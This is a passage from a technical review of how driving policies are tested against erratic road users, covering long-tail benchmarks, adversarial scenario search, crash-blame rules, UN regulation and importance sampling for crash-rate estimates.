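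Distelzweig and colleagues also tested the self-play policy in other kinds of traffic. A run scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on how smoothly the vehicle drives and how well it keeps to its lane. The policy averaged 59 among copies of itself, 47 among cars controlled by SMART, 45 among IDM cars and 37 among replayed drivers. Among cars driven aggressively by another self-play network, it scored 46, about the same as among IDM cars.

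Cautious traffic was harder, with a score of 40. It caused even more trouble for PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that chooses the ego vehicle's path by simulating a small set of IDM-style manoeuvres and picking the best. PDM-Closed scored 24 among IDM cars but only 8 among cautious ones, because cars that kept yielding blocked its way. Unexpected yielding can therefore make a planner fail too, though usually by leaving it stuck.

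These scenes had no working traffic lights or stop signs, so nobody could run a red light. The tested policy also trained with fixed rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues consider Gigaflow's reward randomisation effective as a remedy but say it needs a very large amount of training.

### Jaywalkers and crash sites

Ordinary recordings contain little unusual behaviour, so some researchers add it to their tests. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024), Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues first looked for hard cases in a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. PDM-Closed scored below 60% in 51 of them. Twenty of these had simulation faults, such as a car that began the scene off the road. In eight more, IDM cars behaved in ways they considered unrealistically unsafe, such as running a red light. Thirteen involved basic planner errors, and the last ten involved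 collisions with people or cars that couldn't react.

The team therefore built interPlan, a test of 80 scenes that adds obstacles and road users to nuPlan's recordings. It has ten scenes of each of eight types: construction zones, crash sites, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, using the oncoming lane to pass one, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. Jaywalkers step out near places such as bus stops as the ego vehicle approaches, and the planner is meant to have time to react. In the lane-change scenes, some drivers brake as soon as the ego vehicle starts to enter their lane, while "assertive" ones react only once it is fully in the lane. A planner scores zero if it causes a collision or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

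Only the ten jaywalker scenes clearly contain erratic behaviour. The assertive drivers are inconsiderate but predictable, and a crash site is an unusual scene in which nobody is moving.

SemanticPlan has a wider range of behaviour. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, wrote instructions for more than 50 types of scene and placed them in over 230 nuPlan recordings. A large language model controls one to eight extra road users in each scene. It reads a description of the road user's role and surroundings and chooses an action every two seconds. A pedestrian might pick up an object from the road or get into a vehicle. For walking, the model chooses a direction and speed, and a second network turns them into a realistic path.

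Running the language model live is slow, so the part of SemanticPlan that measures collisions uses three pre-generated versions of each scene. The pedestrians therefore can't react to the ego vehicle, while the cars follow IDM. The pedestrians' movements are more varied than a scripted jaywalker's but still imperfect. In the scene types that a program could check, the road users carried out the intended behaviour 89% of the time. The simulated people moved at about 2 m/s on average, twice as fast as those in nuPlan's recordings.

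Five planners appear in both tests. All figures are out of 100 except SemanticPlan's safety score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Planner | Type | Ordinary nuPlan scenes | interPlan | interPlan, jaywalkers only | SemanticPlan safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | rule-based | 77 | 31 | 66 | 0.51 |
| PDM-Closed | rule-based | 92 | 42 | 48 | 0.77 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 4 | 0 | 0.30 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 10 | 0 | 0.43 |
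| Diffusion Planner | learned | 83 | 26 | not reported | 0.43 |

The rule-based planners did better on both tests. The learned planners had trained only on nuPlan's recordings, and their scores fell sharply in scenes that are rare in those recordings, as would be expected if they lacked relevant experience. Gu and colleagues tested eight planners for collisions, and the planners' safety scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. PDM Hybrid scored highest among those with a learned component. It is partly rule-based and finished just ahead of PDM-Closed.

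Rule-based planners can also react badly. PDM-Closed did worse with jaywalkers than plain IDM because it looked only two seconds ahead. In two scenes, a collision was already unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that horizon. In another, PDM-Closed swerved around the pedestrians at speed instead of stopping. IDM with added rules for changing lanes sometimes pulled out in front of a fast car on the false assumption that the car would brake.

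A planner can also score well on interPlan without doing what the scene requires. PDM-Closed never changed lanes, yet it got 62 in the lane-change scenes, the best result among the existing planners in heavy traffic apart from one IDM variant. Hallgarten and colleagues then added a language model to choose manoeuvres for PDM-Closed. This raised the overall score from 42 to as much as 53, but the jaywalker score stayed at 48 with all three language models they tried. The gain came from getting past obstacles and changing lanes.

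With ten scenes per type, one extra failure can lower the score for that type by up to ten points, so small differences mean little. A later variant for *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) also has 80 scenes. It puts eight kinds of hazard into each of ten base scenes, which balances the types but adds few new places.

### TerraZero's scripted road users

The strongest opposing evidence comes from Applied Intuition, a company that makes simulation software for driverless vehicles. In July 2026 it published *TerraZero*, a self-play system that trains without human demonstrations. It takes road maps from recorded datasets and fills them with random traffic, most of it controlled by the policy in training. To this it adds road users that follow scripts:

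- IDM cars with a normal, assertive or cautious style, which may change during a run, and cars driven by a planner like PDM-Closed;
- jaywalkers who cross away from junctions, and groups of pedestrians at crossings;
- crashed vehicles in several arrangements, including rear-end pile-ups and side impacts;
- construction zones with cones and workers, parked vehicles, and debris.

The policy has about 3.5 million parameters. It scored 70.87 on interPlan's 80 scenes, compared with 63.66 for the best earlier planner and 42.1 for the self-play policy of Distelzweig and colleagues. It scored 71.31 on a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, so the first result wasn't due to a lucky choice of scenes. The same network scored 94.19 on ordinary nuPlan scenes, slightly ahead of Gigaflow's 93.8. These results show that a policy trained without human driving can do well in unusual scenes.

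Most of the lost points were for slow progress, but at-fault collisions also became more frequent. Even the best planner's score for avoiding them fell from 99.0 in ordinary scenes to 95.5 in the larger interPlan set, so it caused collisions roughly four or five times as often in the unusual scenes.

TerraZero's training scenes closely resemble interPlan's test scenes. Both include construction zones, crash sites, jaywalkers and parked vehicles, and some of TerraZero's IDM cars drive assertively, much like interPlan's. The paper acknowledges that interPlan's scenes "resemble scenes the policy already practices". The learned planners that the policy beat had mostly trained on recorded driving that contains few such scenes. The result is good evidence that practising a type of hazard helps a policy handle that type, which is useful to a developer who knows which hazards to expect. It is much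 weaker evidence that the policy would cope with a hazard nobody had thought to script.

The paper doesn't report results for a policy trained without the scripted road users, so how much they contributed to the gain is unknown. Comparing the policy with that of Distelzweig and colleagues doesn't isolate their effect, because the two policies also differ in their rewards, networks and traffic rules. The closest experiment to an ablation varied only the source of the training maps. Five policies trained on different collections of maps had almost the same average safety score, between 0.722 and 0.740, even though one collection had only five synthetic towns. This suggests that the randomised traffic matters more than the maps, but it doesn't show which part of the traffic matters. Training a policy without jaywalkers and then testing it on them would be more informative.

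InterPlan can also reward better manoeuvring more than better reactions to people. The best earlier planner, SPDM, a rule-based relative of PDM-Closed, scored 42 when it considered 15 candidate paths at each step and 63.66 when it considered 60. It improved without any training on unusual behaviour, probably because it found more ways around obstacles.

Some erratic behaviour is missing from TerraZero's training as well. The scripted jaywalkers keep walking until they reach the far side, so none turns back halfway. The tested policy seems to have trained without cyclists, since the generator has no script for them. Every learned driver also receives a high penalty for running a red light, 4.2 at 12 m/s compared with a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Uncoordinated traffic lights partly make up for this, as in Gigaflow, but the learned drivers who cross are still attentive.

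### Lessons from Go

Driving research has not yet shown how a policy with far better than human skill would handle strange behaviour, but Go offers a comparison. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned through self-play and plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by leading it into positions where it made serious blunders, and did not play Go well themselves.

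Go is a useful comparison because two of the three explanations hardly apply to it. Go players don't cooperate, so KataGo had no reason to count on its opponent's help or to develop shared customs. That leaves the third explanation, a gap in experience. Copies of KataGo seldom steered each other into those positions, so it had little chance to learn how to play them. Cornelisse and her co-authors write that self-play is enough to produce strong play against arbitrary opponents in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The Go result shows that this isn't always true. In driving, the copies do cooperate, so a policy can have the other two weaknesses as well.

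The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. Different programs can therefore share a weakness. Driverless cars that run the same policy certainly would, so a situation that makes one car fail could make any of them fail. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness, so adding the failures found so far to a driving policy's training may not fix the policy either.

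The Go opponents' winning rate against KataGo can't be used to estimate how often a driving policy will fail in traffic. Those opponents practised against KataGo until they found what beat it, and they could lose games without consequence. Other road users seldom want a crash and usually try to avoid one. A drunk driver doesn't search for the policy's weak points and would have to hit on one by chance. How often that happens depends on how common the dangerous situations are on real roads. Training an opponent to win doesn't measure that, and neither does optimising road-user behaviour to make one driving policy crash.

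## Searching for road-user behaviour that makes a policy crash

A developer can test how a policy copes with a red-light runner without waiting for one to appear by chance. A program can give the other car a set of movements, run the policy against it, and repeat the run with different movements until the two cars collide. The result is an adversarial scenario, a simulated situation in which another road user's behaviour has been chosen to make the ego vehicle fail.

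### The search problem

Let $x = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ be the accelerations of another road user over $T$ time steps. The search looks for

$$\max_x \; C(x) - \lambda D(x) \qquad \text{subject to } |a_t| \le a_{\max}$$

$C(x)$ measures how close the run came to a collision, often using the smallest distance between the two vehicles. $D(x)$ measures implausibility, for example as $-\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary driver would move this way. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility counts, and the limit $a_{\max}$ keeps the car within what its tyres and brakes can do.

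Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s on a motorway when a car doing 20 m/s cuts in from the next lane. The policy brakes at 8 m/s², starting one second after the car crosses the lane line. The gap shrinks by 5 m in that second, and by another 1.6 m while the ego vehicle slows to the other car's speed. The policy therefore crashes whenever the gap is below about 6.6 m as the car crosses the line.

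Without a penalty for implausibility, a 2 m gap scores as well as a 6 m gap, and better if the score includes impact speed (5 m/s instead of 3 m/s). But at 2 m the collision comes after 0.4 seconds, too soon for almost any driver to react. If real cut-in gaps follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, a 6 m gap is nearly three times as likely as a 2 m gap, and the penalty moves the search towards 6.6 m, the most likely gap that still produces a crash.

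The other car could also cut in at 30 m, the average gap, and then brake to a standstill at 6 m/s². The policy's car needs 64 m to stop and the other car needs 33 m, so they still collide. The search reports one crash or the other depending on whether the plausibility model rates a close cut-in or a sudden stop as less likely.

The search problem grows quickly with the number of road users. In an eight-second scene with ten steps a second, a program must choose 160 accelerations for one car (one forward and one sideways at each step) and 1,600 for ten cars. Many programs therefore control only a few road users and have the rest replay their recorded movements, an arrangement that Ransiek and colleagues call partial control.

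### The likeliest path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. It uses reinforcement learning to train a learner that controls the surroundings of the system under test and scores best when that system fails. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) demonstrated the method on a system that prevents collisions between aircraft. The paper argues that no design can eliminate every failure in an environment as unpredictable as traffic, so engineers need to know which failures are most likely.

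Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car used a version of IDM that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as the car ahead. At each step the learner chose the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensor readings, and received the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a collision} \\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at each step before the end} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,d & \text{if the run ends without a collision} \end{cases}$$

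where $d$ is the distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. The plausibility measure $M$, the Mahalanobis distance, is how far the chosen action lies from the expected one, scaled by how much actions normally vary. The expected action is to keep walking at a steady speed. The large final penalty teaches the learner to cause a collision at all, and the small penalties at each step then push it towards less unusual behaviour.

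The learner found a collision in all three scenes it tried. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of them. In the other, the pedestrian just walked across, and the car was at fault because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. An engineer can fix that flaw, but the reward does not favour crashes where the car is at fault.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed that a search for failures can find only one type. They simulated two cars and two pedestrians, and counted any approach closer than half a metre as a failure. In all 25 failures that the search returned, a pedestrian moved into a car that had already stopped. The team then added a reward for failures unlike those already found. A pedestrian still caused 15 of the next 25, but in four the leading car braked too little,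 and in six the second car came too close to the first.

Most such studies test simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial planner for driverless lorries, and three of its authors work at the lorry developer Torc Robotics. The tests used Applied Intuition's Object Sim to simulate a car cutting in front of the lorry. The search changed where the lorry perceived the car to be, not how the car drove, so the experiment provides more evidence about the search method than about erratic drivers.

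When the team drew the position errors at random from an assumed distribution, the lorry had no collisions in 2,000 runs. An IDM driver crashed in 40% of its runs. Adaptive stress testing made the commercial planner crash in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method draws many sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30%, trains a generator on them, then repeats the process. It caused nine crashes in 300 runs.

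Adaptive stress testing found 284 crashes and the other method found nine, but adaptive stress testing relied on much less likely errors. The average log-probability was −2,870 for its runs and −1,491 for the other method's. If these are natural logarithms, a typical error sequence from adaptive stress testing was about $10^{599}$ times less likely. Warner and colleagues describe the other method's failures as more varied and about as likely as ordinary random errors, so its nine crashes are probably more useful to an engineer than the 284 from adaptive stress testing.

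### Changing recorded traffic

A search can also start from a recorded scene. The program calculates how a small change to a vehicle's path would alter the risk score, makes the change, and repeats until there is a collision. STRIVE is one such optimisation method.

Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic traffic by removing a little of the noise at a time. Left alone, such a model produces ordinary driving. To get a crash, the program adds a push $u_t$ at each step $t$ of the noise removal. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, present a method of this type called E2. Apart from an optional term, it minimises

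$$E\left[\Phi(x_0) + \lambda \int_0^T \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{u_t}{g(t)} \right\rVert^2 dt\right]$$

where $\Phi(x_0)$ is low if the finished scene $x_0$ contains the intended failure, and $g(t)$ is the strength of the noise. The integral is the penalty for implausibility. Its expected value equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here between the pushed scenes and ordinary traffic.

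E2 changes the behaviour of only a few road users. It first searches for groups of vehicles with short times to collision, then uses a language model to filter out those that could not plausibly interfere with the ego vehicle, such as parked cars. Guo and colleagues compared E2 with other methods in a closed-loop simulator, using scenes from the nuScenes driving dataset. Their realism score, where higher is better, compares the motion statistics of simulated and recorded vehicles. Like E2, CTG and CCDiff guide a diffusion model.

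| Method | Runs with a collision | Realism score | Runs with a vehicle off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| CCDiff | 39.9% | 0.70 | 4.11% |
| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
| E2 | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

E2 found the most collisions and kept nearly all vehicles on the road. In a separate comparison, it caused collisions in 51% of runs with a rule-based planner, 51% with IDM and 26% with BITS, a partly learned policy. Ranking the policies by failure rate alone would hide the difference in relative speed at collision, which averaged nearly 20 m/s for BITS and about 2 m/s for the other two.

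The realism score may barely register unrealistic driving. In another test, Guo and colleagues removed the part of the guidance that enforces physical limits and traffic rules, and the score fell only from 0.75 to 0.73. Without that part, the share of runs with a collision rose from 51% to 88%, the average impact speed rose from 2 to 17 m/s, and vehicles left the road 14 times as often.

### Scenarios written in words

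A numerical search may never find a behaviour that a developer can describe in a sentence. *PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the user type that description. A language model looks up similar scenes in a library and writes a structured plan, which a second program turns into code for highway-env, a simple driving simulator. The library combines recordings of urban junctions with hazards that the team specified, such as tailgating at half a metre. Reinforcement learning then trains another car to hit the ego vehicle. SemanticPlan's scenes also start from written instructions, but nobody optimised those scenes against a planner.

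The hostile car caused a collision in 70.8% of runs, compared with 62.8% for an earlier method in the same simulator. The rate was highest when the ego vehicle was turning (80%) and lowest when it was changing lanes (57%). The ego vehicle had not yet trained against hostile cars, so these rates are weak evidence of how a good policy would perform.

To keep the scenes plausible, the team smoothed the vehicles' paths and compared times to collision and post-encroachment times. But they also used those two times to show that their scenes are more dangerous than the earlier method's. A shorter time to collision is evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that a person would drive that way.

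*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the policy's mistakes. It records which parts of the camera image influenced each decision, how uncertain the policy was, and how abruptly its steering and braking changed. A model that handles both images and text analyses the worst moments and writes a diagnosis, for example that the policy detected an oncoming car but steered too little. A language model then writes new scenes for the simulator BeamNG to test that weakness.

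Do and colleagues tested four learned policies on a pool of difficult scenes from SPHINX and two rival methods. Before retraining, the policies completed an average of 22% to 37% of the scenes without an infraction. Parked cars that pulled out and collisions at junctions were among the hardest cases. Not every infraction is a crash, so these figures can't be compared with the collision rates for E2 or PCASim.

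SPHINX has the strictest plausibility check of these methods. A scene must run without errors, obey the simulator's physics and contain only road users who follow the traffic rules. The check is meant to ensure that any failure is the policy's fault. SPHINX gives a car forced to drive the wrong way as an example of a scene to exclude, yet its test includes wrong-way drivers. The paper doesn't explain why, but they may have come from the rival methods.

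SPHINX's filter is also too broad, because breaking a traffic rule doesn't make a crash unavoidable. In the earlier example, a policy that reacts at once can stop in time for the red-light runner, but the filter would remove that scene along with scenes where a crash is unavoidable.

### Erratic behaviour as implausible behaviour

The other plausibility measures have a similar weakness. A model that learns normal driving from recordings will assign a low probability to a drunk driver's behaviour. If it underestimates the probability of red-light running by a factor of 100, $-\log p(x)$ is too high by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ for every scene with a red-light runner, and the search will be biased towards crashes in which everyone drives almost normally. Those crashes are worth finding, but a developer worried about erratic drivers is looking for crashes that involve them.

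Scores based on motion statistics make the opposite error and accept too much. A car that crosses a junction at a steady 12 m/s has ordinary speed and acceleration, whether its light is red or green. The red-light runner therefore passes, but so would a car that drives steadily into a parked lorry in daylight.

Koren and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. Their pedestrian model assumes that people hold their course on average, but they noted that real behaviour could depend on the person's attention and where the car is. A better measure would need data on how distracted or impaired people move.

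### What a found crash proves

A crash in a simulator proves that the policy fails in that situation, provided the simulator represents it correctly. Do and colleagues warn that a search may exploit loopholes in the simulator instead of real weaknesses. Even a real failure might depend on an exact combination of distances that will never recur. Warner and colleagues checked for this by moving the cut-in 5 m closer and 5 m further away without retraining the search. All 200 runs ended in a collision, so the failure didn't depend on the exact distance.

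The failure rates in these papers are shares of the search's attempts and change with its settings, so, like the Go opponents' winning rate, they don't show how often a policy would crash in traffic. When Warner and colleagues varied only the learning rate, with the same lorry and cut-in, the failure rate was 3% at two settings and 96% at two others. Estimating a real crash frequency requires correcting for how the search chose its cases.

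A search that finds no crashes is also weak evidence that the policy is safe. It may have controlled the wrong road user, or kept trying variations of the same behaviour, as it did with the 25 pedestrians. Random sampling can at least put an upper limit on the crash probability. With no crashes in 2,000 independent runs, one can be 95% confident that the lorry's crash probability in that scene was below 0.15%, but only if the assumed position errors were realistic.

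### Crashes that nobody could have avoided

Nobody learns anything about a driving policy from a pedestrian who walks into a stationary car. To set such cases aside, engineers can ask whether a competent driver in the ego vehicle's place would have avoided the crash. The simplest model of such a driver has a reaction time $\tau$ and a maximum braking rate $b$. If the ego vehicle is travelling at speed $v$ and has a distance $s$ in which to stop, the driver avoids the crash by braking if

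$$s > v\tau \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{v^2}{2(s - v\tau)} \le b$$

For the red-light runner, $v$ is 15 m/s and $s$ is 30 m. With $b = 7$ m/s² and a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, the driver can stop in time by braking at 6 m/s², so the crash counts as avoidable and the developer has a fault to fix. With a reaction time of one second, the driver would need to brake at 7.5 m/s², which is more than $b$, so the same crash counts as unavoidable.

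Warner and colleagues used such a rule, calling a crash unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking above 7 m/s², the lorry's limit. By this rule, four of the nine crashes were unavoidable and five were planner failures. However, the required braking rises steeply as the gap closes, so a lorry that brakes too late can turn an avoidable crash into one that the rule counts as unavoidable. On average, the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds more than two seconds before impact. Some of the four crashes may therefore have been avoidable with earlier braking.

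Corso and colleagues revised the search's reward to account for whether the car was to blame for a crash. They judged blame using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that defines a safe distance and how a car should respond when the distance becomes too short. Under these rules, a car that responds properly is not responsible for the crash. They allowed no reaction time because the simulated car had no delay. The car was not at fault in most of the crashes found with the original reward. With the revised reward, it had behaved improperly at some point in every crash, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the time.

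CCTest avoids the filtering step. It uses braking distances and accelerations to calculate the hardest scene that a vehicle could still manage, and tests the policy there (Song, Nouri and colleagues, *From Research to Practice*, 2026). In the cut-in example, a driver who reacts in half a second avoids a crash at any gap above about 4.1 m. A test at 4.5 m can therefore be passed, but the policy that takes a full second to react would fail it.

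The text of UN Regulation No. 157 published by Lexploria requires that automated lane-keeping systems cause no collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". ISO 34502, a standard for scenario-based testing of automated driving, uses the same idea. A driver model can determine whether a crash was preventable, but a search for crashes can't establish whether it was foreseeable, because that depends on how often people behave in the way that led to it. A driver running a red light is surely foreseeable, but a pedestrian sprinting at a stationary car probably isn't.

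The UN adopted broader rules for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026. They consist of Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The draft's central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, 2026).

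Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. In a notice, the United Nations (2026) still called the UN Regulation a draft on 30 July and explained how countries could object, so the later date is more likely for Regulation No. 185.

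The comparison with a human driver doesn't specify a reaction time. A proposed amendment to the UN's guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and no approach would be considered better than another. One manufacturer could then assume a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and another 1 second, and they would disagree about whether the crash with the red-light runner was a failure.

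### What engineers at a carmaker thought

Song and colleagues asked 21 practitioners who test automated driving at one carmaker whether research of this kind is useful to them. The company is unnamed, but two of the researchers work at Volvo Cars. The practitioners first proposed twelve open questions about testing. The two that scored highest concerned systems in which one network handles everything from sensor data to control. The researchers then selected 17 papers relevant to those two questions from 1,389 candidates and presented them at a workshop. Sixteen of the 17 were about generating critical scenarios.

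The practitioners considered most of the methods relevant, and their company already used some similar techniques. They were especially positive about CCTest, because differences between systems are clearest near the limit of what is possible. They also liked methods that learn from real driving data. They saw some value in a simulated pedestrian trained to get hit by the car, although this training can easily produce crashes that no driver could avoid.

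They mainly doubted whether the scenarios were realistic. They found those from one reinforcement learning method hard to interpret, and warned that a search aimed only at breaking a requirement, such as a speed limit, may produce situations that would never arise in real traffic. They also questioned how well such methods handle the number of variables in even a simple scene.

Other obstacles were practical. Many of the company's test scenes are recordings that engineers can't freely search or modify, and its systems don't yet support arbitrary simulation on a large scale. Methods that chain several models would take a lot of work to integrate. The practitioners also wanted a common framework for comparing the methods, which the published failure rates can't provide.

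This is the opinion of one company's staff, who judged the methods from presentations without trying them on their own software. The researchers also looked only for papers on single-network systems, so the review leaves out much of the earlier work, including adaptive stress testing.

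## Testing with rare behaviour made frequent and the estimate corrected

A search for crashes makes other road users misbehave far more often than real ones do, so its results don't give a real crash rate. Importance sampling also makes rare behaviour more frequent, but the developer records by how much and can use this to estimate how often the policy would crash if people misbehaved only as often as they do on real roads.

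### How the correction works

Let $x$ stand for everything that is random in one simulation run, such as where the other vehicles start and what each driver does at every step. In ordinary traffic, a run has probability $P(x)$. Let $I(x)$ be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes in that run and 0 if it doesn't. The crash probability is the expected value of $I(x)$, which means adding up the outcomes of all possible runs, each multiplied by its probability:

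$$E_P[I] = \sum_x I(x)\,P(x)$$

Now suppose the simulator draws its runs from another distribution, $q(x)$, in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\sum_x I(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x I(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x) = E_q[I\,w], \qquad w(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

The result is an expected value under $q$. The developer can therefore draw $n$ runs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$, count each crash as $w(x_i)$ instead of 1, and take the average:

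$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,w(x_i)$$

This works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every run that could happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash.

In the cut-in example from the previous section, the policy crashed whenever the other car cut in less than about 6.6 m ahead. If gaps have a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 10 m, this happens in about 1 cut-in out of 100. If a car cuts in during 1 run in 10,000 and the policy never crashes otherwise, the policy crashes in 1 run in a million. Estimating this rate to within 10% takes about 100 crashes, and so about 100 million ordinary runs.

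If the simulator makes a car cut in during 1 run in 10, the policy crashes in 1 run in 1,000, and 100 crashes take only 100,000 runs. Cut-ins are now 1,000 times too common, so each crash has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is

$$\frac{100 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000}}{100{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

which is the correct answer from a thousandth of the runs.

Putting a cut-in into every run would reduce the number of runs needed to about 10,000, but the test would then miss any crash that happens without one. In theory, the developer could simulate only cut-ins below 6.6 m. Every run would then end in a crash with a weight of one in a million, so a single run would give the exact answer. But this requires knowing which situations make the policy crash and how likely they are, which is what the test is supposed to find out. In practice, developers have to guess which situations are dangerous,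 and the speed-up depends on how good the guess is.

### An early test on a Californian motorway

Early applications to driving covered single manoeuvres, such as one car changing lanes. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used importance sampling to test a driving policy among five other vehicles on about 2 km of the I-80 motorway. They trained several networks to imitate drivers filmed on that road and used the differences between the networks to represent the range of human driving. Each run drew a set of network parameters, starting positions and speeds, about 500 random numbers in total.

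They estimated how often the time to collision would fall below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. To find a good sampling distribution, they simulated 5,000 runs, picked out the most dangerous 1%, shifted the distribution towards those, and repeated this 100 times. Warner and colleagues ran their search on the lorry planner in much the same way.

The resulting traffic boxed in the ego vehicle, and the vehicles behind it started about 20% faster. This traffic produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling. For the rarest events, 100,000 weighted runs gave a probability of 20 in a million, with a standard error of 9 in a million. The same number of ordinary runs gave the same estimate, with a standard error of 14 in a million.

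That gain is modest, and it excludes the 500,000 runs used to find the distribution. For a single test of this policy, ordinary sampling would have been more efficient. For a second policy, which used camera images and ran about 15 times more slowly, the team needed only 20,000 runs to find the distribution.

The team also had to keep the sampled drivers close to the recorded ones, partly because larger changes made the weights numerically unstable. The simulation could therefore make ordinary drivers somewhat more aggressive but was unlikely to produce drunk drivers.

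### Altering only a few decisions

The weights become unstable because a run involves many decisions. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of all the altered decisions in it, so small errors in the sampling distribution multiply. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, give a lower limit on the resulting noise:

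$$\frac{\sigma^2}{P(A)^2} \ge e^{D} - 1$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single weighted run, $P(A)$ is the crash probability, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampling distribution from the ideal one. Each altered decision adds to $D$. Suppose ten cars each make one decision a second for eight seconds, and altering each of these 80 decisions adds 0.1 to $D$. Then $D$ is 8, and an estimate to within 10% takes at least 298,000 runs. If the program alters only three decisions, $D$ is 0.3 and the minimum falls to 35 runs. The unaltered decisions also add some noise, but only a little if the altered ones largely determine whether there is a crash.

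Feng and colleagues therefore altered as few decisions as possible in their naturalistic and adversarial driving environment (NADE). It starts with ordinary motorway traffic in which each driver chooses one of 33 manoeuvres every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 accelerations. The probability of each manoeuvre comes from naturalistic driving data collected in Michigan.

At each step, the program gives every manoeuvre $u$ open to a nearby vehicle a score called criticality:

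$$V(u) = P(u) \times P(\text{crash} \mid u)$$

The first factor is how often real drivers make that manoeuvre in the situation. The second is the chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the ego vehicle. Since the program has no access to the internals of the policy under test, it estimates this chance with a stand-in driver based on IDM and a standard lane-changing model.

The program then picks the vehicle with the highest total criticality $C$ and draws its next manoeuvre from

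$$q(u) = \varepsilon\,P(u) + (1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{V(u)}{C}$$

All other vehicles behave naturally. If no manoeuvre is dangerous, the program changes nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the chosen driver behaves naturally half of the time and otherwise makes a dangerous manoeuvre, choosing more critical ones more often. If a cut-in is the only dangerous option and has a natural probability of 1 in 10,000, the driver cuts in about half of the time, and each cut-in has a weight of about 1/5,000. If the driver stays in the lane, the weight is 2.

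NADE altered fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres by vehicles near the ego vehicle. There were no close cut-ins or crashes in 2,000 km of ordinary simulated traffic, but NADE produced many of both over the same distance. It reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of about 500 for an ego vehicle driven by IDM and the lane-changing model, and by about 6,000 for one trained by reinforcement learning.

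The size of the second speed-up is uncertain. The main test of that policy took 23,200 runs, but when the team repeated the test ten times with each of three values of $\varepsilon$, the average number of runs ranged from 2,270 to 9,400. One possible reason is that a test ends once its estimated error is small enough, and that estimate can be too low if no crash with a large weight has occurred yet.

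### Learning when to misbehave

NADE calculates the sampling probabilities with a fixed formula. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose them. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the few steps that mattered were hard to learn from among so many uneventful ones, a problem known as the curse of rarity. They therefore deleted every step without immediate danger and joined up the rest, a method they call dense learning. In a preliminary experiment, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network learned to cause crashes from the remaining 0.7%, but made no progress when trained on all the data.

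For the actual test, causing as many crashes as possible would be the wrong goal. The network should make the estimate precise, so its reward for each run is

$$r(x) = -I(x)\,w_q(x)\,w_b(x)$$

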